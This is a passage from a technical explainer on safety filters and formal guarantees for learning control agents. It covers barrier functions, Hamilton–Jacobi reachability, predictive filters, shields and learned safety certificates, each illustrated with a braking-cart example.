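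Many useful claims combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the claim "the cart eventually leaves the strip, and until then it never touches the wall while moving" has two parts that need separate arguments.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory of safety and liveness to properties with numerical values, such as the time between a request and its answer. One late answer refutes a claimed maximum response time, but no finite run can refute a claimed long-run average, whether the times so far are too long or too short, because later answers can always offset them. The same applies to recovery times. A single visit of 21 steps refutes the claim that the cart never needs more than 20. If the claim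 is that it needs 8 steps on average in the long run, a thousand visits averaging 12 are strong evidence against it only if we assume that future visits will resemble past ones.

### Two promises, two kinds of support

A designer may promise that an agent will avoid certain states or that it will return from them. The designer may support either promise with a proof or a test.

| | Supported by proof | Supported by test |
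|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | With d ≥ v²/3.2 and a floor that takes off at most 0.4 m/s², the braking cart never touches the wall while moving. | After 1,000 independent runs without a crash, crash rates above 0.3% are excluded with 95% confidence. |
| **Return** | On a dry floor, a cart that enters the strip at up to 1 m/s and pushes back fully is out within ten steps. | In Daneshmand and colleagues' simulations, 91.3% of the recovery controller's interventions on the robot Ant did not end in a fall. |

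An agent with a formal guarantee is therefore not always safer than one that has only been tested. A proof that an agent will return to safe states still allows it to enter hazardous ones any number of times, while a test of avoidance can be good evidence that the agent rarely fails. Return and avoidance can be legitimately connected, since some proofs of avoidance work by showing that the agent can always return. But going from a measured recovery time to a guarantee that the agent avoids failure requires two arguments, one for moving from recovery to avoidance and another for moving from measurement to proof.

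### From fast recovery to safety

Suppose a designer has cut the cart's recovery time and wants to conclude that the cart is now safer. The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent detects the hazardous states it enters.
2. The hazardous states are reversible.
3. The return comes before the harm.
4. The agent does not enter hazardous states more often than before.

If they all hold, faster recovery means less time at risk. Each of them can fail without any change in the measured recovery time.

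**Detection.** An alarm that triggers only in the last metre ignores speed, so it comes too late for a cart approaching at 4 m/s. An alarm that compares distance with stopping distance would do better, but it would need a speed sensor. Gärtner points out that detection and correction mechanisms must withstand the faults they handle. If the cart measures its speed from wheel rotation, a wet floor can make the wheels lock and slide, so the sensor reads zero while the cart is still moving. The same fault then lengthens the stopping distance and disables the alarm.

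**Reversibility.** Chen and colleagues motivate their definition with a self-driving car that drifts out of its lane, perhaps because a neighbouring vehicle is crowding it. The car can steer back, so it makes sense to measure how quickly it recovers. If it hits the neighbouring vehicle first, steering back doesn't undo the collision. Recovery can also be partial. A battery that overheats and then cools has left the hazardous state but may have permanently lost some capacity. If the designer's description of the state includes only temperature, the battery appears to recover fully every time.

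Some systems can behave incorrectly for a short time without causing harm. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) proposes **bounded-time recovery** for systems that can tolerate a short outage in an emergency, as long as it ends in time. The system in *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2020) detects a crashed computer and moves its tasks to working ones, but may produce wrong outputs in the meantime. *REBOUND* extends the approach to attacks and to faults other than crashes. It describes bounded-time recovery as a weaker guarantee than hiding every symptom of a fault, but sufficient for many physical systems, because inertia and thermal capacity prevent their state from changing quickly.

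A recovery mechanism must respond soon enough to prevent harm, but the recovery itself can take longer than the time to harm. A cart that enters the strip at 1.5 m/s and coasts hits the wall after 0.67 seconds. If it pushes back immediately, it recovers safely even though recovery takes 1.5 seconds, because it starts slowing at once and stops 0.44 m from the wall. At 1.5 m/s the cart covers that distance in 0.29 seconds, so any longer delay before it pushes back leads to a collision. If the alarm comes 0.3 seconds late, the cart hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s. The longest delay must therefore be short enough to prevent harm even by the fastest route. A short average delay doesn't ensure this, because a mean of 0.1 seconds is compatible with an occasional delay of half a second.

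**Frequency.** The theory of fault tolerance mostly assumes limits on how often faults occur. Arora and Kulkarni assume that a run has only finitely many faults, because progress generally can't be guaranteed if faults never stop, and add that a long enough pause between faults is also sufficient. This is reasonable for power cuts, but a learning agent often enters hazardous states through its own choices, and faster recovery can make those choices more attractive.

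Suppose the cart loses 1 point for each step it spends in the strip, and cutting through the strip saves enough time to earn 5 points. With a recovery time of 8 steps, the shortcut loses 3 points overall, so an agent that maximises reward stays out. With a recovery time of 3 steps, the shortcut gains 2 points, so the agent takes it whenever it can.

The table shows what could happen to the cart's total exposure.

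| Per 1,000 steps | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Entries into the strip | 10 | 30 |
| Mean steps per visit | 8 | 3 |
| Steps spent in the strip | 80 | 90 |
| Mean steps outside per visit | 92 | about 30 |

The recovery time has fallen by more than 60%, but the cart spends 12.5% more time in the strip. It would have had to enter the strip 26 times or fewer to spend less time there. The last row is roughly the durability that Chen and colleagues measure. An agent spends a share r/(r + b) of its time in hazardous states, where r is the mean time to return and b is the mean time until the next entry, so that share cannot be calculated from r alone.

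The mean can also fall without the cart becoming much better at getting out. If the cart still makes ten visits of 7 steps each, and adds twenty in which it clips the edge of the strip for a single step, the result is again 30 visits with a mean of 3 steps. The long visits are barely shorter than before, and the mean has fallen mainly because of the added one-step visits.

The effect of the extra exposure on failures depends on how the harm arises. If every step in the strip carries a 0.1% risk of failure, the expected number of failures per 1,000 steps is 0.08 with slow recovery and 0.09 with fast recovery. If the risk comes from entering, say because somebody may be standing just inside the strip, and is 0.5% per entry, the figures are 0.05 and 0.15, so the cart with fast recovery fails three times as often. If the strip is hot and the cart is at risk only from its fifth consecutive step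 inside, again at 0.1% per step, the cart with slow recovery spends 40 steps at risk and can expect 0.04 failures. The cart with fast recovery can expect none if each of its visits lasts exactly 3 steps, even though it spends more time in the strip overall.

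## Proving avoidance when the dynamics are known

The earlier proof is easy because the cart follows a fixed policy of braking until it stops. A cart that has to reach a destination must do more than brake, and its policy may be a neural network that changes with every round of training. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) points out that verifying such a policy in advance means covering every state it could meet, and starting again after each update. The usual alternative is to check each action instead of the whole policy. A **safety filter** sits between the policy and the motor, lets safe actions through and changes the others.

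An action that avoids failure on the next step can still make it impossible for the cart to avoid failure later. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a stricter test. An action passes only if every state it can lead to is free of failure and has at least one action that also passes. The test must never pass a dangerous action, though it may reject harmless ones.

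The states that have a passing action form a controlled invariant set, so an agent that starts in one of them and takes only passing actions never fails. Engineers have four main ways to describe such a set. The table, which draws partly on a comparison by Schoellig and colleagues, shows which part of each method takes the most work. All four require limits on the disturbances and a model of the dynamics, but no information about the policy.

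| Method | How it describes the safe set | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | a formula, h ≥ 0 | find a valid h | solve one small optimisation problem |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | a value for every point on a grid of states | solve an equation over the whole grid | look up a value |
| Predictive safety filter | only indirectly, as the states from which a safe plan exists | find a small set that is known to be safe | plan many steps ahead |
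| Shield | a list of states and permitted actions | search a finite model | look up the list |

### Barrier functions

A **barrier function** h assigns each state a number that is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. To prove that the system never leaves the set, it is enough to prove that h never drops below zero.

In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, for smooth enough systems, a set is invariant exactly when h is not falling anywhere on its edge. A filter that used this condition directly would do nothing until the system reached the edge and then intervene abruptly. Forbidding h to fall at all would be much too strict. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a condition between the two:

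dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (It can also be replaced by a more general increasing function of h.) The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If it starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which is above zero however long one waits. If every state has an available action that satisfies the condition, h is a **control barrier function**.

For the cart on a dry floor, take h = d − v²/4. This is the distance that would be left over if the cart braked fully from now on. Write u for the braking. The distance falls at the rate v and the speed falls at the rate u, so

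dh/dt = −v + uv/2.

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives, for a cart moving forwards,

u ≥ 2(1 − αh/v).

At 5 m and 4 m/s, h is 1. With α = 1 per second, the cart must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes 1.8 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged, and if it proposes 0.5 m/s², the filter applies 1.5 m/s² instead. The required braking rises as h shrinks, reaching 2 m/s² at h = 0, which is the most the motor can deliver. A cart that is standing still or rolling back satisfies the condition whatever action it takes. The cart therefore always has an available action that satisfies the condition, so the proof holds.

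If the policy keeps commanding the cart to drive into the wall, the filter applies the minimum braking throughout. After two seconds, the cart is about 26 cm from the wall and moving at 0.7 m/s. After three seconds, it is 5 cm away and moving at 0.05 m/s. It keeps slowing down and never reaches the wall.

The designer chooses α. With α = 4, the cart could coast at 5 m but would have to brake harder later. With α = 0, h is not allowed to fall, so the formula requires full braking whenever the cart moves forwards, and the cart could hardly approach anything. Every positive α gives the same guarantee if the filter acts continuously. Real filters act at intervals, so they check the predicted next state instead. For a cart that acts ten times a second and must keep at least 90% of its h at each step, the required braking at 5 m and 4 m/s is 1.49 m/s², practically the same as with the continuous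 filter.

Among the actions that satisfy the condition, Ames and colleagues choose the one closest to the proposed action. For a wide class of systems the condition is linear in the action, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. For the cart, the solution is just the larger of two numbers. The safety theorem also requires the resulting controller to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how sharply its action can change with the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program produces such a controller.

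Most of the difficulty is in finding h. The obvious candidate, the distance d, doesn't work, because it falls at the rate v and no amount of braking changes the speed instantly. The formula d − v²/4 stops working if the floor may be wet. At h = 0 the cart would then need 2.4 m/s² of braking, and it has only 2. The formula h = d − v²/3.2 does work on the wet floor, where the condition becomes

u ≥ 0.4 + 1.6(1 − αh/v).

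At 5 m and 4 m/s, this h is already zero, so the filter brakes fully, whereas the dry-floor filter would have accepted a command of 1.5.

For systems with limited motors, Ames and colleagues choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and let h be the smallest safety margin the system would have at any time during it. For the cart under full braking, the smallest distance to the wall is d − v²/4, which gives the formula above. Where nobody can work out the manoeuvre on paper, a computer can search for a polynomial h. It usually fixes some of the unknowns while it solves for the others, and the set it finds may be smaller than necessary. A suitable h exists in principle, because Ames and colleagues state that if some controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, then any smooth function that describes the set and does not flatten out at its edge is a control barrier function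 on it.

A good choice of h can also handle requirements that don't look like "stay inside this set". A robot walking over stepping stones must land each step on a stone, and it falls if it misses by a few centimetres. Ames and colleagues draw two circles so that a foot that stays inside one and outside the other must land on the stone. Each circle gives one barrier function, and in simulation both functions stayed at or above zero as the robot crossed stones at varying distances.

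### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

One can calculate h instead of guessing it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a game in which a controller steers the system away from the failure set against a disturbance that pushes it toward the set. The disturbance may respond to the controller's choice at every instant. Wind doesn't respond to the controller, but one of the possible gusts is the same as the worst response, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

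Let ℓ(s) be the distance of a state from the failure set, counted as negative inside it. Let V(s, T) be the smallest ℓ that the system reaches within T seconds if both sides play as well as they can. With no time to move, V is simply ℓ. A computer then lengthens T in small steps and updates V at every point of a grid by the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which for this purpose reads

∂V/∂T = min(0, maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(s, u, w)).

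Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V in each direction of the state space. The inner part gives the change in V under the best action against the worst disturbance. The outer minimum prevents V from rising again, because a failure cannot be undone. The states where V is zero or less form the **backward reachable tube**, from which the disturbance can force a failure within T seconds.

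For a cart moving at 4 m/s on a dry floor, with ℓ equal to the distance d, the tube covers distances up to 1.75 m after half a second, 3 m after one second and 4 m after two. It then stops growing because the braking cart has come to rest. At every forward speed, V converges to d − v²/4, the same function as before, but this time it did not have to be devised by hand.

From every state outside the final tube, the action that achieves the maximum in the equation keeps the system outside. For a cart moving forwards, that action is full braking. A filter can pass the policy's actions through unchanged while V is well above zero and switch to the maximising action as V approaches zero. Up to the accuracy of the grid, this lets the agent use the whole viability kernel, whereas a barrier function found by hand or by search usually covers only part of it.

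Computing the tube takes exponentially more computation as state variables are added, as in dynamic programming. Faster hardware doesn't remove this growth, but it has made more calculations practical. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that computes a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours on such calculations, then load the result into the robot as a fixed table that was valid only under the assumed conditions, such as a dry floor. A robot that can recompute the tube many times a second can use its latest estimate of the floor conditions, although the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

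Weekly and Bayen's solver takes 16 milliseconds with four variables and 31 grid points per variable. With 51 points per variable it takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for 30 updates a second. If the time per grid point stayed the same as in the 31-point case, six variables with 31 points each would take 15 seconds, and the twelve variables of a typical drone or robot model would take more than 400 years. Weekly and Bayen say that they "only move the constants". They also warn that rounding can put states very near the edge of the tube on the wrong side, so a filter needs a margin there.

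Bansal and colleagues address the growth problem mainly through decomposition. Two carts on separate tracks have four variables in total, and a grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points. Since neither cart affects the other, two grids of 10,000 points are enough. Few systems separate completely, though many do in part. For linear systems, formulas can also give V at a single state without a grid. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, but the approximation must then be checked.

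### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't describe the safe set at all. It looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduce a filter of this kind for learning agents. At each step, it searches for a sequence of N actions that

- changes the proposed action as little as possible,
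- keeps every predicted state within the constraints, and
- ends in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe for ever.

If it finds such a sequence, it applies the first action and repeats the search at the next step. If it finds none, it continues with the last plan it found, and when that plan runs out, the terminal controller takes over. The system therefore always has a complete plan to safety, provided it had one at the start and the model is correct.

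For the cart, the terminal set can be "standing still, not past the wall", and the terminal controller keeps it standing. Suppose the cart is at 5 m and moving at 4 m/s, actions are chosen ten times a second, and the policy's proposed action is always to coast. With a horizon of 30 steps, the filter allows the first step of coasting, because full braking afterwards would still stop the cart 0.6 m from the wall. It also allows a second. On the third step the cart has to brake at about 1 m/s², and after that as hard as it can, so it stops more or less at the wall. The barrier filter with α = 1 would have made the cart brake from the first step.

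With a horizon of only 20 steps, every plan that reaches the terminal set from 4 m/s starts with full braking, even if the wall is 100 m away, because stopping from that speed takes 20 steps of full braking. A short horizon makes the cart much less useful, although the filter is no less safe. The designer can lengthen the horizon, which makes each search slower, or enlarge the terminal set, which takes more work in advance.

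Planning can handle many more variables than a grid can, because the computer computes one trajectory instead of covering the state space. But it has to solve the planning problem again at every step. For linear dynamics and constraints, this is another quadratic program. For nonlinear dynamics, the problem is harder, and a solver may miss a plan that exists. This makes the filter more cautious, but it is still safe because the previous plan remains valid.

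Disturbances make the prediction less certain the further ahead it goes. Designers usually compensate by tightening the constraints along the plan, so the cart on a possibly wet floor would have to plan to stop some way short of the wall. If the real system departs from the model by more than the designer allowed for, there may be no plan that satisfies the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make the filter fail in this way. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to where the original problem can be solved.

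### Shields from a finite model

If the model has finitely many states, a computer can check each one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to eliminate states in repeated passes, as Heim and Spröwitz did with their running models, but treats the problem as a game against the environment. Each pass removes every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to failure or to a state already removed.

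This is easy to do by hand for a coarse version of the cart. Let n, from 0 to 6, be the number of free cells between the cart and the wall, and let the speed k be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the cart lowers its speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, then moves that many cells. The floor is slippery, so a moving cart may slide one extra cell. The cart crashes if it would move more cells than are free.

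Slowing down is the safest action for a fast cart. From speed 2 it then moves one cell, or two if it slides, so it can still crash if it has fewer than two free cells ahead. From speed 3 it moves two or three cells, so it needs at least three free cells. The first pass therefore removes five states.

The second pass removes two states, those with speed 3 and either three or four free cells. With four free cells, a cart that slows down and slides ends up at speed 2 with one free cell, a state that the first pass removed. Its other actions are worse. The same reasoning applies to three free cells. With five, slowing down leaves the cart at speed 2 with at least two free cells, a state that has not been removed. The third pass removes no states.

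| Speed | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | pass 1 | pass 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | pass 2 | safe | safe |

The 21 remaining states are the winning region, which is the viability kernel of this model. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome stays in the region. With speed 2 and five free cells, the cart may slow down or keep its speed but not speed up. With four free cells it must slow down, because keeping its speed and sliding would leave it at speed 2 with one free cell. Every state in the region has at least one permitted action, so the cart never crashes. On a floor that isn't slippery, the same procedure removes only four states.

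*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) requires a shield to be correct and to interfere as little as possible. This shield meets both requirements within its model, because it blocks an action only when that action would let the environment force a crash. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) adds that the guarantee holds during and after learning.

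The search takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of variables. Könighofer and colleagues report that shielding methods can handle billions of states, and that designers can shrink a model a lot by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the 2017 construction, the agent counts as having won any run in which the environment does something the model rules out, so safety is no longer guaranteed from then on. This would happen if the floor let the cart slide two cells.

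Treating the environment as an opponent can also leave no permitted actions. If the cart's brakes could fail at any time, no moving cart would be safe. A **probabilistic shield** instead permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk of failure within the next few steps at or below a threshold ε. Könighofer and colleagues show that the total risk can still exceed ε, because the shield doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose an agent takes four steps, each time choosing between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of failure, and the total risk may not exceed 10%. The shield permits the risky action on the first step, since the agent could choose the harmless action on every later step. If the agent doesn't fail, the shield permits the risky action again for the same reason. An agent that takes the risk every time fails in 34% of runs. A shield that counted past risks would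 avoid this, but it is harder to compute and more restrictive.

Könighofer and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a grid world with wind. With ε = 0, it learned to fly the long way round a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it took a shorter route, learned faster, and earned more reward than with ε = 0 or no shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test in which an agent can slip into lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but had accidents throughout training. Both experiments built the shield from a correct model of the grid, so they don't test how well shielding works when the model is wrong.

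### Masking, replacing and projecting

If the agent is still learning, how a filter handles a rejected action affects what the agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle one. For example, when the cart is at 5 m and moving at 4 m/s, the barrier filter with α = 1 accepts braking between 1.5 and 2 m/s², so it rejects a policy's choice to brake at 0.5 m/s².

**Masking** restricts the policy to the range from 1.5 to 2, so it never proposes 0.5. **Replacement** discards the 0.5 and substitutes a safe action, such as full braking or a random action from the range. **Projection** substitutes the closest safe action, 1.5. All three keep the guarantee.

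Masking requires computing the full set of safe actions before the policy chooses, and a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted choice. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist if the options are "turn left", "turn right" and "stop". Replacement by a fixed backup action requires none of these, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when there isn't time to compute the full safe set.

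Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the agents safe, and replacement, a comparatively simple method, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Performance improved further when the agent received a small penalty each time the filter intervened. Two control tasks are not much to generalise from, but they show that changing an action as little as possible isn't always best for learning.

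One reason is what Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call **action aliasing**. Whether the cart proposes 0, 0.5 or 1.4 m/s², projection changes it to 1.5 and the reward is the same, so the agent can't tell that 1.4 was nearly right. The effect on learning depends on where the filter sits in the algorithm. If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, the agent can still estimate the filter's effects from experience. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. For the cart, the executed action wouldn't change at all, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but that adding a penalty proportional to the size of the correction could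 make this arrangement as good as the other or better.

An agent trained behind a filter may never learn to be safe by itself. Under projection without a penalty, a cart that always proposes to coast gets the same reward as one that proposes the right braking. Both are safe with the filter in place, but if somebody removes it after training because the cart has never crashed, the coasting cart will hit the wall.

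### Conflicts, dead ends and runaway states

A filter that works with one constraint may fail when a second is added. Suppose another cart is following closely, and a second barrier function limits braking to 1 m/s² to avoid a collision from behind. Avoiding the wall requires at least 1.5 m/s². The cart can meet either condition alone but not both, so the quadratic program has no solution. If one of the requirements is only a preference, the designer can relax it. Ames and colleagues relax stability, the requirement that the system settle at a target, as far as necessary to preserve safety. A designer who can't accept either collision has to put both into one failure set and compute a single safe set for it, which brings back the problem of dimension. The resulting filter would have slowed the cart earlier, before the two requirements conflicted.

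Filters can also leave an agent stuck. For example, a cart may be able to steer but have a policy that always heads straight for its loading bay. If a pillar stands in the way, the closest safe action in front of it is to stop. The policy then proposes the same action again, so the cart never crashes but also never reaches the bay. Finding a way round is arguably up to the policy, since the filter only guarantees safety, but a filter can at least keep the destination reachable. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that keep a drone out of states from which it could no longer reach its destination, for instance because its battery would run out. If the agent also keeps trying random actions now and then, it will eventually get there.

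A more surprising problem is that a filter can respect its constraint perfectly and still drive the system out of control. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

The constraint is that x₁ must not go below zero, and it doesn't involve x₃. Left alone, x₃ decays if a = −1 and grows if a = 1. An ordinary controller stabilises the system in both cases. With a barrier filter added, the system still stabilises if a = −1. If a = 1, the filter keeps x₁ at or above zero, as guaranteed, but x₃ grows without limit.

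This happens because the filter has to stop x₁ from falling too fast. With the settings that Choi and colleagues use, it keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from going negative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, can't go negative either. That sum is the term that feeds into x₃, so the filter only allows it to push x₃ upwards. With a = 1, once x₃ is positive it grows at least as fast as eᵗ, or about 22,000-fold in ten seconds, and no action that the filter permits can stop it. The filter wasn't needed to prevent a violation, because the ordinary controller alone also kept x₁ from going negative. The filter intervened because that controller lowered x₁ faster than the barrier condition allows.

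Choi and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. The filter kept the pole within 60° of upright, but the cart kept drifting farther along its track. They derive **minimum-phase conditions** for whether the variables outside the constraint can settle while the filter is active. For linear systems with a single input, those variables must settle when left alone, as x₃ does with a = −1. If they don't, as in the example with a = 1, Choi and colleagues conclude that the designer must not use the filter. The cart and pole meet a weaker condition, which requires only that a suitable controller can make the remaining variables settle. With such a controller, the cart still drifted at α = 2 per second but stayed within bounds at α = 10.

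None of this contradicts the safety theorem. If a runaway x₃ is harmful, the designer should have included it in the failure set. But it is easy to leave out, because x₃ was under control until somebody added the filter.

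## Guarantees when the model or the safety check is learned

Nobody can compute the Hamilton–Jacobi value on a grid for a robot with twelve state variables, and barrier functions for such robots are hard to guess. Engineers therefore often train a neural network to approximate one or the other. The proofs for safety filters assume the exact function, so they don't automatically apply to a filter that uses the network.

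Overestimating the safety margin is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose a network approximates the cart's d − v²/4 to within 0.2 m. At 3.9 m and 4 m/s the true value is −0.1, so the cart can't avoid a crash, but the network may output +0.1, and the filter would let the cart into that state. At 4.1 m and the same speed, the network may output −0.1 where the true value is +0.1, and the cart only brakes earlier than it has to. If the designer knew that the error never exceeds 0.2 m, the filter could brake fully whenever the output would otherwise fall below 0.2, and the cart would never crash. Training alone doesn't establish such a limit, but checking the network over a whole region can. Sampling gives a weaker, statistical version.

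### Training towards a condition

DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a network V to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at a large number of sampled states. It penalises the residual

r = ∂V/∂T − maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(s, u, w),

which is never positive for the exact value. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, point out that DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only the positive ones are dangerous. A positive residual pushes V above its true value, so the filter can mistake a doomed state for a safe one. A negative residual only makes the filter more cautious.

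ConDR therefore trains the network towards r ≤ −ε, where ε is a small margin such as 0.02. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem never exceeds the true V and is at most εT below it, so a filter using the exact solution would never classify an unsafe state as safe. But training only approximates that solution, and the trained networks still had positive residuals at 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and a variant of it.

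The remaining errors can still cause collisions. In one simulation, an aircraft had to evade a pursuer that followed a learned policy. All runs started from states that a grid calculation had classified as safe. The aircraft collided in 16% of runs without a filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR, even though ConDR's network misclassified only 0.06% of the truly unsafe states as safe. One likely reason is that the errors lie close to the edge of the safe set, where the pursuer drives the aircraft. The filter also derives its evasive action from the slope of V, which can be wrong even where V has the correct sign.

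A network can also satisfy the condition and be useless, because the condition only protects an agent that starts in a state the network classifies as safe. When Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that stops V from sinking too low, the network classified every state as unsafe. It had no positive residuals, but the filter overrode every command. In a simpler version of the pursuit, the aircraft collided in 35% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter.

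*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) trains a network to estimate a different quantity, the smallest total disturbance that would make the agent fail while a fallback policy tries to prevent it. For a cart braking fully on a dry floor, this is 2√d − v, the extra speed that a sudden shove would have to give the cart to make it fail. At 5 m and 4 m/s, that is about 0.47 m/s. The paper proves that if the filter switches to the fallback whenever this quantity drops to D or below, an agent that starts with at least D is safe against all disturbances that add up to less than D. The proof again requires the exact quantity, and the paper states that its guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned one. In simulations, and on a four-legged robot avoiding a small drone, the learned filter balanced safety and progress better than the alternatives tested.

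### Checking every state

Proving that a trained network satisfies a condition throughout a region means covering infinitely many states. A computer can do this by calculating bounds that hold for the whole region. For example, if h = d − v²/4, then for all states with d between 4.9 and 5.1 m and v between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s, the lowest possible h is 4.9 − 4.1²/4, or about 0.70, so a single calculation shows that all these states are safe. For distances between 3.9 and 4.1 m at the same speeds, h could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.30. Because h could be positive or negative, the result is inconclusive, and the computer splits the region into smaller ones and repeats the calculation on each.

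*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies a neural barrier function by checking that its output is negative at every failure state and that, wherever the output isn't negative, some available action satisfies the barrier condition. The method divides the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the dynamics over each one. If the condition holds for the worst-case combination of these bounds, it holds throughout the triangle. If it fails even for the best-case combination, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits the triangle across its longest edge.

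Vertovec and colleagues tested six small networks, with at most 256 units in a layer, and all six passed. The quickest check took 1.7 seconds and used 1,432 regions, while the slowest took 36 minutes and used three million. An older kind of solver, which reasons about the exact formulas, needed over ten minutes for the network that was quickest to check.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, alternate between training and checking a network that describes a set of states a fixed backup policy should never leave. A search finds states where this fails, and the network trains on them. When the search finds no more, a solver either proves that none exist or returns one that the search missed. Earlier methods searched only near known failures, so they often called the slow solver too early. Clement and colleagues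 instead use decision trees to map whole regions of failing states. The finished network serves as a filter that allows an action if the next state stays in the certified set and otherwise switches to the backup policy. In a test with a small racing car, the filter recorded no violations on a real track that was new to it.

However, the solver checks the safe set against a model of the car, a second network that Clement and colleagues train to learn how the car moves under the backup policy. Their safety theorem assumes that this network matches the real car exactly at every certified state. A safe set certified for a model of the car on a dry floor would again be wrong on a wet one.

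Givens and colleagues prove that if r really is at most −ε everywhere, the guarantee still holds under any modelling error that changes the max–min term in the residual by no more than the margin ε. Using this result requires a bound on the modelling error. Some methods estimate this bound from data by modelling the dynamics with Gaussian processes.

### What calibration promises

Some networks are too large to check this way, and some take camera images, whose full range of possibilities nobody can write down. Engineers can still measure such a network's errors on examples and bound them statistically. A common method is **conformal prediction**, which requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings.

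Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to a filter that gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, they collect n dangerous actions that were not used in training. An action counts as dangerous if the backup policy can no longer bring the agent to safety afterwards. The threshold is the k-th lowest of these actions' scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down and δ is the acceptable miss rate.

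With 99 dangerous actions and δ = 5%, k is 5. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the original 99, which puts it in one of the five lowest places. The probability of this is 5%, even if the network is poor. But a poor network also gives many harmless actions high scores, so the filter refuses them.

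The calculation requires the examples to be **exchangeable**, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the policy keeps learning and proposes different actions, or the floor becomes wet, the new actions no longer come from the same source as the examples, and the 5% no longer applies.

Even when the guarantee does apply, the 5% is only an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. With 99 examples, about one set in ten produces a filter that misses more than 8% of dangerous actions. The 5% is also the share of dangerous actions that the filter accepts, which differs from the share of accepted actions that are dangerous. Suppose the filter accepts 5% of dangerous actions and 90% of harmless ones. If 1% of proposed actions are dangerous, about 0.06% of accepted actions are dangerous, but if half of proposed actions are dangerous, about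 5% of accepted actions are.

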